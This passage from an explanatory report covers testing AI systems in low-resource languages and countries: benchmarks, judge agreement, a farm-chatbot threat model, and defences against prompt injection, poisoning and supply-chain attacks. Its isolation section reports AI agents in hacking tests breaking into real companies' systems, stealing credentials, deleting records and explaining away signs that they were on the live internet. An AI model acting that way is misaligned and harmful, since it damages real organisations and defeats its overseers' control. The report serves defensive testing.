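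Model A's poor Telugu may also have limited the damage. It only partly completed 36 percent of the fraud tasks in Telugu, compared with 14 percent in English. A model with better Telugu might finish them. The Telugu team also tried a small filter model that checks requests before they reach the agent. It flagged 99 percent of the fraud prompts and 96.5 percent of the prompts about sensitive information. But the team does not report how many harmless Telugu requests the filter would block, which a helpline would need to know before installing it.

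Two automated judges also scored the agents. This table gives the share of tasks on which each judge disagreed with people:

| Language | Judge C, fraud | Judge C, leaks | Judge D, fraud | Judge D, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |

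In Telugu, both judges disagreed with people on 35 to 40 percent of tasks. Random guessing would produce disagreement half the time, so Judge D was no better than guessing on leaks in Hindi, and both judges were little better on leaks in Kiswahili. Judge D's developer claims support only for English. Disagreement was even higher in Mandarin, at 34 to 65 percent, partly because people could not classify many of the answers. Outside Mandarin, the judges were usually more lenient than people, so a tester relying on them would report too few failures.

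The AI models' judging of Kiswahili looked far worse in this exercise than in the earlier one. Agents' actions are harder to judge than chat answers, and the two exercises used different models as judges. The organisers had also moved the models' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet, so human annotators were less likely to copy them.

### Translated tests and tests written locally

A translated test lets a tester compare languages on the same questions, and it costs less than a new one. But it measures only the harms the original writers thought of, and some questions lose their meaning in translation. Canada's team, for example, translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers under Canadian law, which made some of the prompts invalid.

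*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) presents careful translations of two English tests into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Professional translators did the work, and a coordinator for each language reviewed it. One test has school science questions. The other checks whether models give fluent but wrong answers that repeat common false beliefs about subjects such as health and law.

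| Model | Science, English | Science, African average | Truthfulness, English | Truthfulness, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 99.5% | 92.4% | 82.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 77.0% | 80.4% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.0% | 42.9% | 73.6% | 43.5% |

These are 2024 models, and newer ones would probably do better. The team, which had funding from OpenAI, acknowledges that both tests lean heavily towards American and European topics. A good score in Hausa is therefore only weak evidence that a model can handle false beliefs that circulate in Kano.

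*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines translated tests with local material, such as African tweets and news stories. It covers 64 African languages, 15 tasks and 22 datasets, but few languages have every task. Translation is tested in 58 languages and hate speech detection in 15. On average, GPT-4o scored more than 25 points lower in 14 African languages than in English, and Gemma 2 27B scored more than 40 points lower. AfroBench mostly measures language skills and knowledge. A ministry could use it to rule out a model that barely understands Wolof, but would need another test for harmful answers.

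The bias test without caste questions described earlier is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, adapted it to India as follows:

1. They collected stereotypes through an open online form, which drew 241 responses from all regions, and kept those that at least three people mentioned. They added others from published research and looked for a reliable article on each, which left 307.
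2. They compared BBQ's question templates with this list. They removed 16, such as one about Jewish people and greed, adapted 20, and kept 164 unchanged.
3. They wrote 139 new templates, including all 25 on caste. In one, two people discuss their plans for money, and the question is which of them is business-minded. One has a surname common in the Baniya caste, which a stereotype links with business. The short version of the story does not give the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". A longer version does.
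4. Two people who knew Indian society reviewed each new template, and the team used only those that both approved.
5. Software translated the English examples into seven Indian languages and back again. Where the meaning had shifted too far, a speaker corrected the translation. The result was 49,108 examples per language.

The usual bias score for the short stories takes the number of times a model picks the stereotyped group, subtracts the number of times it picks the other group, and divides the result by the number of questions. But half the questions ask who fits the stereotype and half ask who doesn't, so a model that follows the stereotype every time picks each group equally often and scores zero, the same as an unbiased model. Tomar and colleagues therefore added a second score, the share of answers that follow the stereotype, which would be 100 percent for a model that always follows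 it.

The Indian test exposed more bias than BBQ did, even in English. Llama's bias score on disability, for example, was 0.11 on BBQ and 0.33 on the Indian test. The Indian model Sarvam scored close to zero on BBQ's short stories but showed bias on the new test. The researchers suspect that its training data included BBQ, which is another reason to write new questions. Respondents to the online form did not have to identify themselves, so nobody can tell how many came from the castes that suffer most from these stereotypes.

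### How to build a local test set

The tester first lists possible harms, drawing on local cases. For a helpline for pregnant women, these cases might come from call records, midwives, complaints to clinics and local newspapers. The tester should give priority to cases reported by several independent sources, but also include rare ones that could kill someone.

Next, native speakers write the prompts. The tester describes a situation and asks them what a caller would say, because speakers given an English sentence tend to translate it stiffly. If callers mix languages, the prompts should too. Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject, so that the test also catches wrongful refusals. The tester should also state the country and dialect, since the law and the right place to seek help depend on them.

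At least two people then label each answer separately, without seeing the automated judge's label. They record whether the answer is harmful, whether it is a refusal, whether it is correct, and whether it makes sense and is in the right language. They also need a "cannot tell" option. A native speaker can judge the language, but a midwife should judge the medical advice. The labelling instructions have to cover polite refusals, because annotators found that models avoided a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi.

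#### Measuring agreement

The share of answers on which two annotators agree can be misleading. If 95 percent of answers are acceptable, two people who mark everything "acceptable" without reading it agree every time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person gave the same number of each label at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The same formula can compare people with an automated judge. The Japanese results in the ten-language exercise include these counts for one model:

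| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

The observed agreement is (319 + 41) ÷ 400 = 0.90. The chance that both would say "acceptable" is 359/400 × 319/400 = 0.716, and the chance that both would say "unacceptable" is 41/400 × 81/400 = 0.021, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.737. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.737) ÷ (1 − 0.737), or about 0.62.

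For the other model, observed agreement was higher, at 95 percent, but kappa was only 0.52. People found just 30 unacceptable answers from this model, so agreement by chance was more likely. The judge caught 11 of those 30, and 41 of the 81 in the table. A tester who saw only the 95 percent figure would not know that the judge had missed almost two-thirds of this model's unacceptable answers.

Kappa was 0.83 for BharatBBQ's template reviews. If kappa is much lower for a local test, the annotators should discuss the disputed answers and rewrite the instructions before scoring the rest. Some disagreement will remain. In the ten-language exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their own verdicts on a second reading. Their team suggested rating harm on a scale with several grades instead of yes or no.

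#### Checking the automated judge

An AI judge can save testers a lot of work if they know how often it is wrong in each language. Suppose a judge checks 2,000 answers in Hausa and flags 100 as harmful. People review all 100 and confirm 90. They also review a random 300 of the 1,900 answers that the judge passed and find that 15, or 5 percent, are harmful. This suggests that about 95 of the 1,900 are harmful, for an estimated total of 185. The estimated failure rate is therefore about 9 percent, compared with the 5 percent the judge reported, and the judge caught only about half of the harmful answers.

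Reviewing the 300 passed answers is essential because the flagged ones can't show what the judge missed. The estimate is still rough, since 15 missed answers in 300 is consistent with a total of about 55 to 155. For a service where one bad answer could be fatal, people should read every answer to the most dangerous questions.

Checks in one language don't cover another. Aziz and colleagues had people review 600 of their judge's verdicts and found a kappa of 0.787, but an overall figure like this can hide poor results in a single language. The tester should also choose a judge that isn't one of the models being tested. In the Indian pilot, Llama 3.1 8B was both the judge and one of the five models tested.

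### Whether the newest models still need separate tests

Some evidence suggests that the language gap is closing. In Uhura, GPT-4 averaged 49.5 percent on science in the African languages, while OpenAI's later model o1-preview averaged 92.4 percent. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as safe in Yoruba and Pidgin as in English. Aziz and colleagues found that the models they studied already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that developers could improve refusals without starting again in each language. If these improvements continue, a ministry with little money might do better to spend it on checking medical accuracy.

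Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model than the one that did well in Yoruba and Pidgin, refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English but between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages. The test has only 14 prompts, so each one shifts the result by 7 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also warns that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in less-resourced languages and mixed-language prompts. The Forum is an industry body with no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

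None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown how far those models have closed the safety gap. Many public services will use smaller, cheaper models anyway, and these had some of the largest gaps. Separate testing still seems necessary, but its size can depend on the model. A ministry could start with 60 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones, each in English and the local language, and have local speakers read all 240 answers. At three minutes each, that takes 12 hours. A clear gap between the two languages would be enough to delay the launch. Even if none of the 60 harmful requests in the local language produced a harmful answer, the true rate could still be 5 percent, so a health service would need the larger test before opening to the public.

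## Security against attack and misuse

Security differs from reliability and robustness because an adversary chooses what to send, watches the result and tries again. A low failure rate therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a chatbot obeys a hostile instruction in 1 of every 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance. Testers still count failures, but they also have to find out how much damage a single successful attack could do.

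### A threat model for a farm-advice chatbot

A *threat model* describes what needs protection, who might attack it, and how they could reach it. A tester with little time can use it to decide which attacks to try first.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A farmer phones or sends a message, often by WhatsApp. Software turns speech into text and usually translates it into English. The service fetches a weather forecast or soil data if needed, and searches a library of farming manuals. A language model writes an answer from this material, and more software translates the answer and reads it aloud. A spoken question passes through at least four models. Most of the libraries draw on dozens of sources, and some on more than 100. Eight organisations worked on one of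 the services.

The table gives a threat model for an imaginary service of this kind, which also lets farmers check whether a fertiliser subsidy has arrived.

| To protect | From whom | Route | Local condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer's subsidy record and past questions | A relative, employer or trader | The same handset | Several people share a phone |
| Farmers' money | Fraudsters | False payment instructions in a chat | Mobile-money transfers are quick and hard to reverse |
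| Trust in the service | People posing as officials | A lookalike account, or a visit to "register" farmers | Farmers often join through an extension officer, who advises them on behalf of the state or a charity |
| Correct advice on seed and pesticide | A dishonest dealer | An altered document in the library | Many outside bodies supply the content |
| The software | Criminals | A model that somebody altered before the operator downloaded it | Few models exist for local languages, and some are of uncertain origin |
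| Messages and call recordings | Intruders, or a foreign authority | The company that stores them | The servers are abroad |

The entries on shared phones, mobile-money fraud and impersonation are assumptions. A tester should check them with farmers, the mobile operator and the police before spending much on them.

A fraudster can impersonate the chatbot without having access to it, by opening an account with a similar name and asking farmers for a fee to keep their subsidy. No test of the model would find this, so the tester has to check whether users can be fooled, for example by showing 30 farmers a mixture of real and fake messages and counting how many would pay. The operator can help by never asking for money or a PIN in a chat, and by announcing that rule on local radio.

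False advice from one altered document could also affect people who have never used the chatbot. In interviews, farmers told the researchers that they often share what they learn with other farmers.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents from the library as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places an instruction in text that the model will read, hoping it will obey. The attacker can type the instruction into the chat or hide it in a document or web page. If the instruction is hidden, a farmer who asks an innocent question may trigger the attack without knowing.

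To test for this, the tester uses a copy of the service, puts harmless instructions into messages and documents, such as a request to include a nonsense word, and counts how often the word appears in the answers. The test should run through the whole service, in spoken Swahili or Hindi as well as written English, because safeguards may be weaker in local languages and because translation changes the text before it reaches the model. In an example from Collis and colleagues, the software turned a Hindi speaker's "mushroom" into "mosquitoes". A similar error could make a hostile instruction harmless, or change it enough to get past a filter that would have caught the original.

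Filters can also block ordinary questions. Translation software sometimes renders a Hindi spelling of "paddy" as "money", so a filter that looks for payment fraud might reject a question about rice. The tester should therefore also send ordinary farming questions and count how many the filter blocks.

The pass mark depends on what the model can do. For a chatbot that only gives advice, a reasonable standard is that it obeys none of the attacker's instructions in 300 varied attempts and wrongly blocks few legitimate requests. Meeting this standard doesn't show that the chatbot can resist attacks the tester didn't think of. Both agents in the July 2025 joint exercise failed some of the tasks with hidden instructions, so an operator should expect some attacks to succeed.

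To protect payments and personal records, the operator should rely on database permissions rather than on how the model behaves. The tester logs in with the chatbot's own credentials, without using the model, and requests another farmer's record from the database. The service passes only if the database rejects every such request, because then even an attacker with full control of the model can't get the record.

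### Data poisoning

In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds malicious data to a model's training data so that the model later gives wrong or harmful output. A similar attack on a farm-advice service would target the library it draws on, since a false pesticide dose in a trusted manual could go straight into its answers.

A tester can check the library's defences by having a colleague submit 20 documents, five of them with wrong doses, to a copy of the library through the usual channel. The service passes if the reviewers stop all five and the operator can restore the earlier version of the library within an agreed time. The farm-advice teams already needed qualified staff to check documents for outdated or wrong content, so the same people could do this work. An operator who uses daily questions to notice unannounced model changes can also use them to detect an altered document, if some of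 the questions are about doses.

There is no equally good test for a model that another organisation trained. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and a tester is unlikely to guess the phrase. The tester can ask where the training data came from and who could change them, but should record the risk as untested if the supplier doesn't know.

### Data leakage

*Data leakage* is the release of information to someone who has no right to it. A chatbot may show one user's messages to another, a supplier may keep recordings that the operator thought were deleted, or a model may repeat personal details from its training data.

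The tester creates accounts for invented farmers, gives each one a distinctive detail such as a made-up debt, and tries to obtain that detail from other accounts. The service passes if none of the details appears anywhere else. The tester then follows one message through the service and lists every organisation that stores it, in which country and for how long. The service fails if the operator can't complete this list, even if no detail has leaked.

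Services used on shared phones need a separate test. A second person uses the phone to ask about a farmer's subsidy, and the service passes if it requires a code before answering. The code should not be the farmer's mobile-money PIN, because asking for the PIN trains farmers to give it to impostors.

Storage abroad also makes it harder to act on a leak. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a country that hosts none of the computing and makes up a small share of a supplier's market may have nobody it can effectively hold responsible. Some of the farm-advice teams started hosting their models within the country, mainly in India, to get answers faster. This may also make local law easier to apply, but the operator still needs to check where backups and logs go.

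### Supply-chain compromise

In a *supply-chain compromise*, an attacker alters software, data or a model before it reaches the operator. A small team may be especially exposed if it downloads a speech model for a local language from a stranger's account because no better one exists.

The basic check uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The tester calculates the hash of every downloaded file and compares it with the one the developer published, preferably somewhere other than the download site. The download passes only if every hash matches exactly.

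A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not that it is safe. The tester should therefore also open the file on a computer with no network connection or personal data, and repeat the safety tests there. Compressed copies are a common difficulty, because a smaller version made by a volunteer for an old laptop won't have the same hash as the original. The operator may do better to make its own compressed copy from the original.

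### The assessment in Kenya and Bihar

Eticas assessed a farm-advice platform used in Kenya and Bihar as part of its work with GIZ. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't name the platform, but it may be one of the five services described above, which GIZ also oversaw.

The developers had taken care to base answers on reliable sources. They validated answers against selected sets of questions, measured how well the system found relevant passages, and had people review sensitive topics. But the platform had no structured defence against prompt injection and no plan for responding to AI-specific incidents, and its governance documents were well behind its technical development. Because several organisations supplied the data, models and services, the assessors paid particular attention to who was responsible for accuracy, updates and harm once advice reached a farmer.

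Basing answers on a checked library mainly protects farmers from honest mistakes. It gives less protection against an attacker, and may even help one who alters the library, because the model is instructed to rely on it. The paper reports missing defences, but it doesn't report that anyone attacked the platform or that the assessors tried to, so it doesn't show how easily an attack would succeed.

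The missing incident plan is probably the easier gap to close. Suppose a farmer calls at nine in the evening to report that the chatbot asked for a fee. A plan would name who can switch the service off, who saves the logs, and who warns other farmers in their own language. Without one, each of the eight partners could reasonably assume that another will act. The operator can test the plan with an unannounced drill, which passes if the service is offline within, say, 30 minutes and back on a clean version the next day.

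### What the ETSI standard requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) contains 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on British and American security guidelines and a British government code of practice. It assigns duties to developers, to the "system operators" who put a system into use, and to those who control the data. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

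| Provision | Who | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Developer and operator | Shall |
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | Developer and operator | Shall |
| Repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use | Developer and operator | Shall |
| Publish hashes for model components shared with others | Developer | Shall |
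| Test before launch | Operator, with the developer's support | Shall |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Developer and operator | Should |
| Publish a policy for reporting weaknesses | Developer and operator | Shall |
| Write, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery | Developer and operator | Shall |
| Repeat security tests after a major update | Developer | Should |

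A platform with no AI-specific incident plan would not meet the standard. But an operator could meet every requirement without hiring an independent tester, because doing so is only a recommendation.

The standard also lets an operator use a poorly documented model if it records the reason, for example that there was no other supplier, assesses the risk, adds controls and shares the documentation with users. A ministry that needs a Gikuyu speech model might well depend on this provision. It should check that the extra controls exist, because recording the reason does not by itself protect anyone.

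ETSI sets no pass marks, so a tester can confirm that a company has tested for prompt injection but cannot use the standard to judge whether the failure rate is too high. A companion specification covers how to assess conformity. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* reports that ETSI calls EN 304 223 the first globally applicable European standard for AI cybersecurity. However, a European standard has no legal force in Kenya or India unless a law or contract there adopts it. A buyer could copy the provisions in the table into a contract, change both instances of "should" to "shall", and add its own pass marks.

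### Anvil, an Indian testing tool

Commercial security testers are expensive for a small agency, so free or cheap tools would help. India is funding one called Anvil. In October 2025 the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) named it among five projects chosen from more than 400 proposals. The company Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Dharwad are to build it. It is meant for *penetration testing*, in which testers attack a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and for evaluating language models and other generative AI.

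Anvil still seems to be unfinished. In July 2026 the government listed 13 projects as selected under its programme for safe and trusted AI, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government identifies 20 indigenous AI model proposals under IndiaAI mission* (2026). Storyboard18 reports that the government has also described the 13 as under development. An agency with a launch date should not plan around Anvil yet. When it is ready, buyers will need to know which Indian languages it covers, whether it can test a whole service or only a model, and how many weaknesses it finds that testers have planted in a system. They should also ask for results on speech, since a tool that only sends typed messages would miss much of what happens on a farm helpline.

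### Permission, legal protection and disclosure

In many countries, entering a computer system without permission is a crime even if the intruder means well. A tester therefore needs written authorisation before starting. The authorisation should list the systems, accounts, methods and dates that the owner allows, and name somebody who can stop the test at any hour.

Security testers usually need permission from more than one organisation. A ministry can authorise attacks on its own chatbot, but not on WhatsApp, the cloud company or the weather service that supplies its forecasts. The tester should get permission from each owner or replace that owner's part of the system with an imitation.

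The owner can also promise in writing not to sue or report testers who stay within the agreed limits. This promise, often called a *safe harbour*, binds only those who sign it and may not stop a public prosecutor. EN 304 223 requires a policy for reporting weaknesses but offers testers no legal protection. A university should therefore ask a local lawyer about computer crime and data protection law before its students begin, and should not leave them to carry the risk personally.

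A tester who finds a weakness should report it privately to the operator, with enough detail to reproduce it, and agree on a publication date, commonly 90 days later. If farmers are losing money in the meantime, the operator should warn them at once, without details that would help other attackers. If the operator doesn't reply, the tester can go to the national computer emergency team, such as CERT-In in India. The published report can describe the weakness and the repair without including the working attack.

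### Isolation from live systems

Security tests should run on a separate copy of the service, with invented users, phone numbers that reach no one and no connection to real payments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case where this separation failed. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was testing the models' hacking skills in environments built by an outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

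In four incidents, the models broke into real organisations' systems. One model published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The instructions had not stated which systems were in scope.

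Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It attributes them only partly to the configuration error, because it also found that the models had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. This is the company's own account, and it has given METR, an outside evaluation organisation, access to investigate independently.

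A laboratory that uses AI agents as testers should state the scope of the test in the agents' instructions, because one model attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that it had no authorisation. Instructions alone are not enough, because another model kept going in most reruns that made it more obvious that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The network itself must therefore block outside connections. Before every session, somebody should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

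The laboratory should also monitor network connections during the test. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. An alarm on outgoing traffic could have stopped the test within minutes.

A test environment that starts out isolated may not stay isolated. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes how an OpenAI test agent broke out of its test environment and reached live systems at Hugging Face, a site where many developers download open models. Some tests give the model internet access on purpose. In one such test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A university with no night staff should avoid tests with internet access.

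Testing a farm chatbot is much less dangerous than testing a model's hacking skills, but a test left connected to live systems could still send fake payment requests to thousands of real farmers. Before sending the first test message, the tester should replace the contact list, remove the live payment keys and check both changes with a colleague.

### Whether open-weight models help

An *open-weight* model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. People disagree about whether such models improve safety in a country with few security staff.

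The main argument for open-weight models is control. A ministry can keep messages on its own server and continue to use a version it has tested, even if the supplier withdraws it. Local researchers can examine the model and retrain it to behave more safely, an advantage that Brookings, an American research institute, discusses in an essay on Africa. They can also test attacks on their own copy in an isolated system, without asking the supplier for permission or putting real users at risk.

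India's experience with Mythos, a closed model that is good at finding software weaknesses, shows that depending on a foreign supplier can delay access. In July 2026, India was negotiating with the American authorities and Anthropic to use the model, but US export restrictions were an obstacle. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, was meanwhile using other models that offered about 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities. By October, CERT-In had access and was testing with limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. A smaller country would have less bargaining power and might wait longer.

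Aid can also increase dependence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, announced in May 2026, could leave many health, education and farming services built on one company's model, with an uncertain future once the subsidy ends.

One argument against downloadable models is that attackers can download them too. They can test attacks on a private copy for as long as they like, with no supplier to notice or block them, and then use the ones that work on the ministry's chatbot. They can also remove the model's safeguards and use it to write scam messages. A supplier can fix a weakness in a hosted model for every customer at once, but a downloaded copy stays vulnerable until someone at the ministry, who may also have other IT duties, replaces it.

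Running a model locally also takes equipment and power. Brookings cites a survey of African data scientists in which only 1 percent had their own graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. It also cites an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan countries. If a service is offline for hours, its data is still protected, but farmers cannot use it.

Part of this disagreement is about whether open models should be available, which a small country can't decide. They are already available worldwide, and a fraudster in Nairobi can use one regardless of what the ministry installs. The ministry can decide only which model it runs and where. Staffing seems to matter more in that decision than openness, because a neglected server in the capital may be easier to break into than a well-run one abroad.

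A team of two giving crop advice without personal data would probably do better to use a hosted service, whose supplier handles most of the security, and keep a tested open model in reserve in case access ends. The case for local control is stronger with sensitive records, but only if somebody installs updates and reads the logs. The imaginary farm service could avoid much of the problem by keeping its subsidy records away from the language model. To check whether a payment has arrived, a farmer can press 2 and enter a code, and an ordinary database can answer.

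## Resources and independence of local testers

A university may know how to run all the tests described so far but still be unable to do so. It may depend on a developer for access to the model, on a foreign company for computing power and on a ministry for patient records. Any of them can refuse to help or set conditions.

A tester is *independent* if it can choose what to test, run the test, repeat it and publish the result. Adan and colleagues similarly define independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources, and who have the means to repeat the tests and continue testing over time.

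A skilled tester, such as a ministry's own statistician, may have no say in which systems to examine or whether the public sees the results. A team can also take part in a test without controlling any of it. The Barcelona ultrasound study credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images, but reports no role for them in its design or analysis.

Independence is also different from third-party status, which means having no tie to the developer. Amnesty International had no tie to the welfare system in Telangana, yet it could not run its audit. Uhura, which tests science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, had several authors who worked for OpenAI, and the company gave the team free credits. The team still designed its own test and reported large drops in accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI could have ended the team's access, so the team could not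 count on being able to repeat the test.

### What testing costs

Computing needs can differ about a thousandfold. Dias gives the figures for HELM, Stanford University's broad comparison of language models, and Adan and colleagues describe the two African projects. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor.

| Project | What the team did | Computing | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
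| HELM | Compared 30 language models in 42 scenarios | 19,500 GPU-hours for open models, and $38,001 for access to closed ones | Not stated |
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Trained and tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | About 20 GPU-hours | A Hewlett Foundation grant |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa | Built a collection of 115,000 tweets in five languages for detecting sentiment | University computers and some paid cloud services | No outside funding; volunteers labelled tweets |

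A single processor would need more than two years to do HELM's work and less than a day to do Sunbird's, but the projects had very different aims. HELM measured seven qualities, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, and sent each model about 580,000 queries on average. A clinic that has already chosen a chatbot needs to test only that chatbot.

Suppose a university sends a chatbot 1,500 questions, 300 in each of five languages. HELM used about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) per query, so at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the test would use about a million tokens and cost about $10. The bill might reach $100, because less-resourced languages cost more per useful answer and some models use many more tokens to reason at length. But if two people each spend three minutes reviewing every answer, their work takes 150 hours in total and costs $750 at an assumed $5 an hour.

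People and data are therefore the main expense in many of the tests a clinic or ministry would want:

| Test | Equipment | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of a chatbot in local languages | A laptop and online access | Native speakers and a subject expert |
| Error rates of a hospital alert by age and sex | A laptop | Patient records with outcomes, and permission to use them |
| Local check of an ultrasound model | One consumer graphics card | Images labelled by local clinicians |
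| Comparison of small speech models | Tens of GPU-hours | Recordings and accurate transcripts |
| Study of a small open model's internal workings | One or a few rented processors | A machine learning specialist |
| Broad comparison of many large models | Thousands of GPU-hours | Paid access to closed models |

A small university could probably afford to test AI systems, except for very large open models that it would have to run itself. According to Dias, processors on Google Cloud cost from about $500 a month for the least powerful to $64,000 for the most powerful, and a very large open model may need dozens of advanced ones. Free software such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore, can send the test questions and record the answers. AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of the AfroBench test, is designed for groups with little computing power.

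Legal requirements can add more to the cost than computing does. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, combined federated learning, which trains a model without moving data off the devices that hold them, with blockchain cryptography. Both are expensive, but it needed them to comply with data protection law in Kenya and rules elsewhere in the region on keeping data within a country. Dias thinks anonymisation could have given equivalent protection for a fraction of the cost. It may give less protection to hospital records from a small town, where a patient's age, ward and date of admission may be enough to identify them.

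A budget should also allow for repeated tests. If a supplier changes its model every three months, a $1,000 test repeated after each change will cost $4,000 a year. If prices are in dollars, a fall in the local currency can use up the budget before the year ends. Grants and free credits usually last for one project. Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the programmes that supported their African cases and found none that renewed automatically. The commercial providers did not publish their rules on what researchers may publish, so a university should get those rules in writing before it starts.

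### Who controls the tests

Adan and colleagues call their framework PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into two kinds. *Design authority* is the power to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to set and how to score them. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs.

Access covers the terms on which a tester gets resources, such as how long they last and whether the provider can withdraw them. Adequacy covers how rigorous the test is and how well it fits local conditions. A tester's independence depends on both. For example, a team with excellent local test questions but only three months of credits has no assured way to continue testing after that, and more training in test design would not solve this problem.

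The researchers looked for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three people coded each project separately and settled their differences by discussion.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird; SAfriSenti | African-led | African-led | High |
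| InkubaLM, a small language model from the South African company Lelapa AI | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Uhura; AfroBench; IrokoBench | African-led | External | Partial |
| Kenya's work in the July 2025 exercise on agents | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Kenya's work in the ten-language exercise | External | External | None documented |
| Barcelona ultrasound study; an American study of medical models and African herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
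| A Kenyan critique of OpenAI's medical test HealthBench; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Of the critique or review only |

African teams that led the design but relied on others for resources were at most partly independent, a position Adan and colleagues call *dependent innovation*. IrokoBench, for example, covers 17 African languages and drew on five separate short-term sources of money, credits and computing. Adan and colleagues use the term *extractive collaboration* when the African team controls neither design nor resources. They describe teams with at least partial control of resources as well as design as having *constrained independence*, because these teams still lack the means to expand or continue.

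The Barcelona team needed only one consumer graphics card, so equipment was not always the obstacle. The African hospitals lacked the combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority they needed to run the study themselves.

### Kenya and Canada in the joint exercises

To find out whether this pattern comes from poverty, Adan and colleagues also examined the international network's three joint testing exercises, in which most participants are high-income countries. Ten members took part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, giving 29 records, one per institute per exercise.

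The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the ten-language exercise, Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, wrote the guide for human annotators and led the analysis. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them.

Kenya's role had grown by July 2025. Its team built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. This brought Kenyan risks into an international test. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, and the lead institutes set the scoring rules. Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea all contributed to the design without leading the exercise, and of the four, only Kenya has no record of running models.

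Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. It translated and annotated Farsi and Cantonese material, wrote the analysis for both languages and helped with cybersecurity, but there is no record of it running models in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so low national income cannot fully explain this division of work. Canada's institute may have preferred language work, and Kenya's may have agreed to the same division, but the public documents do not give the reason.

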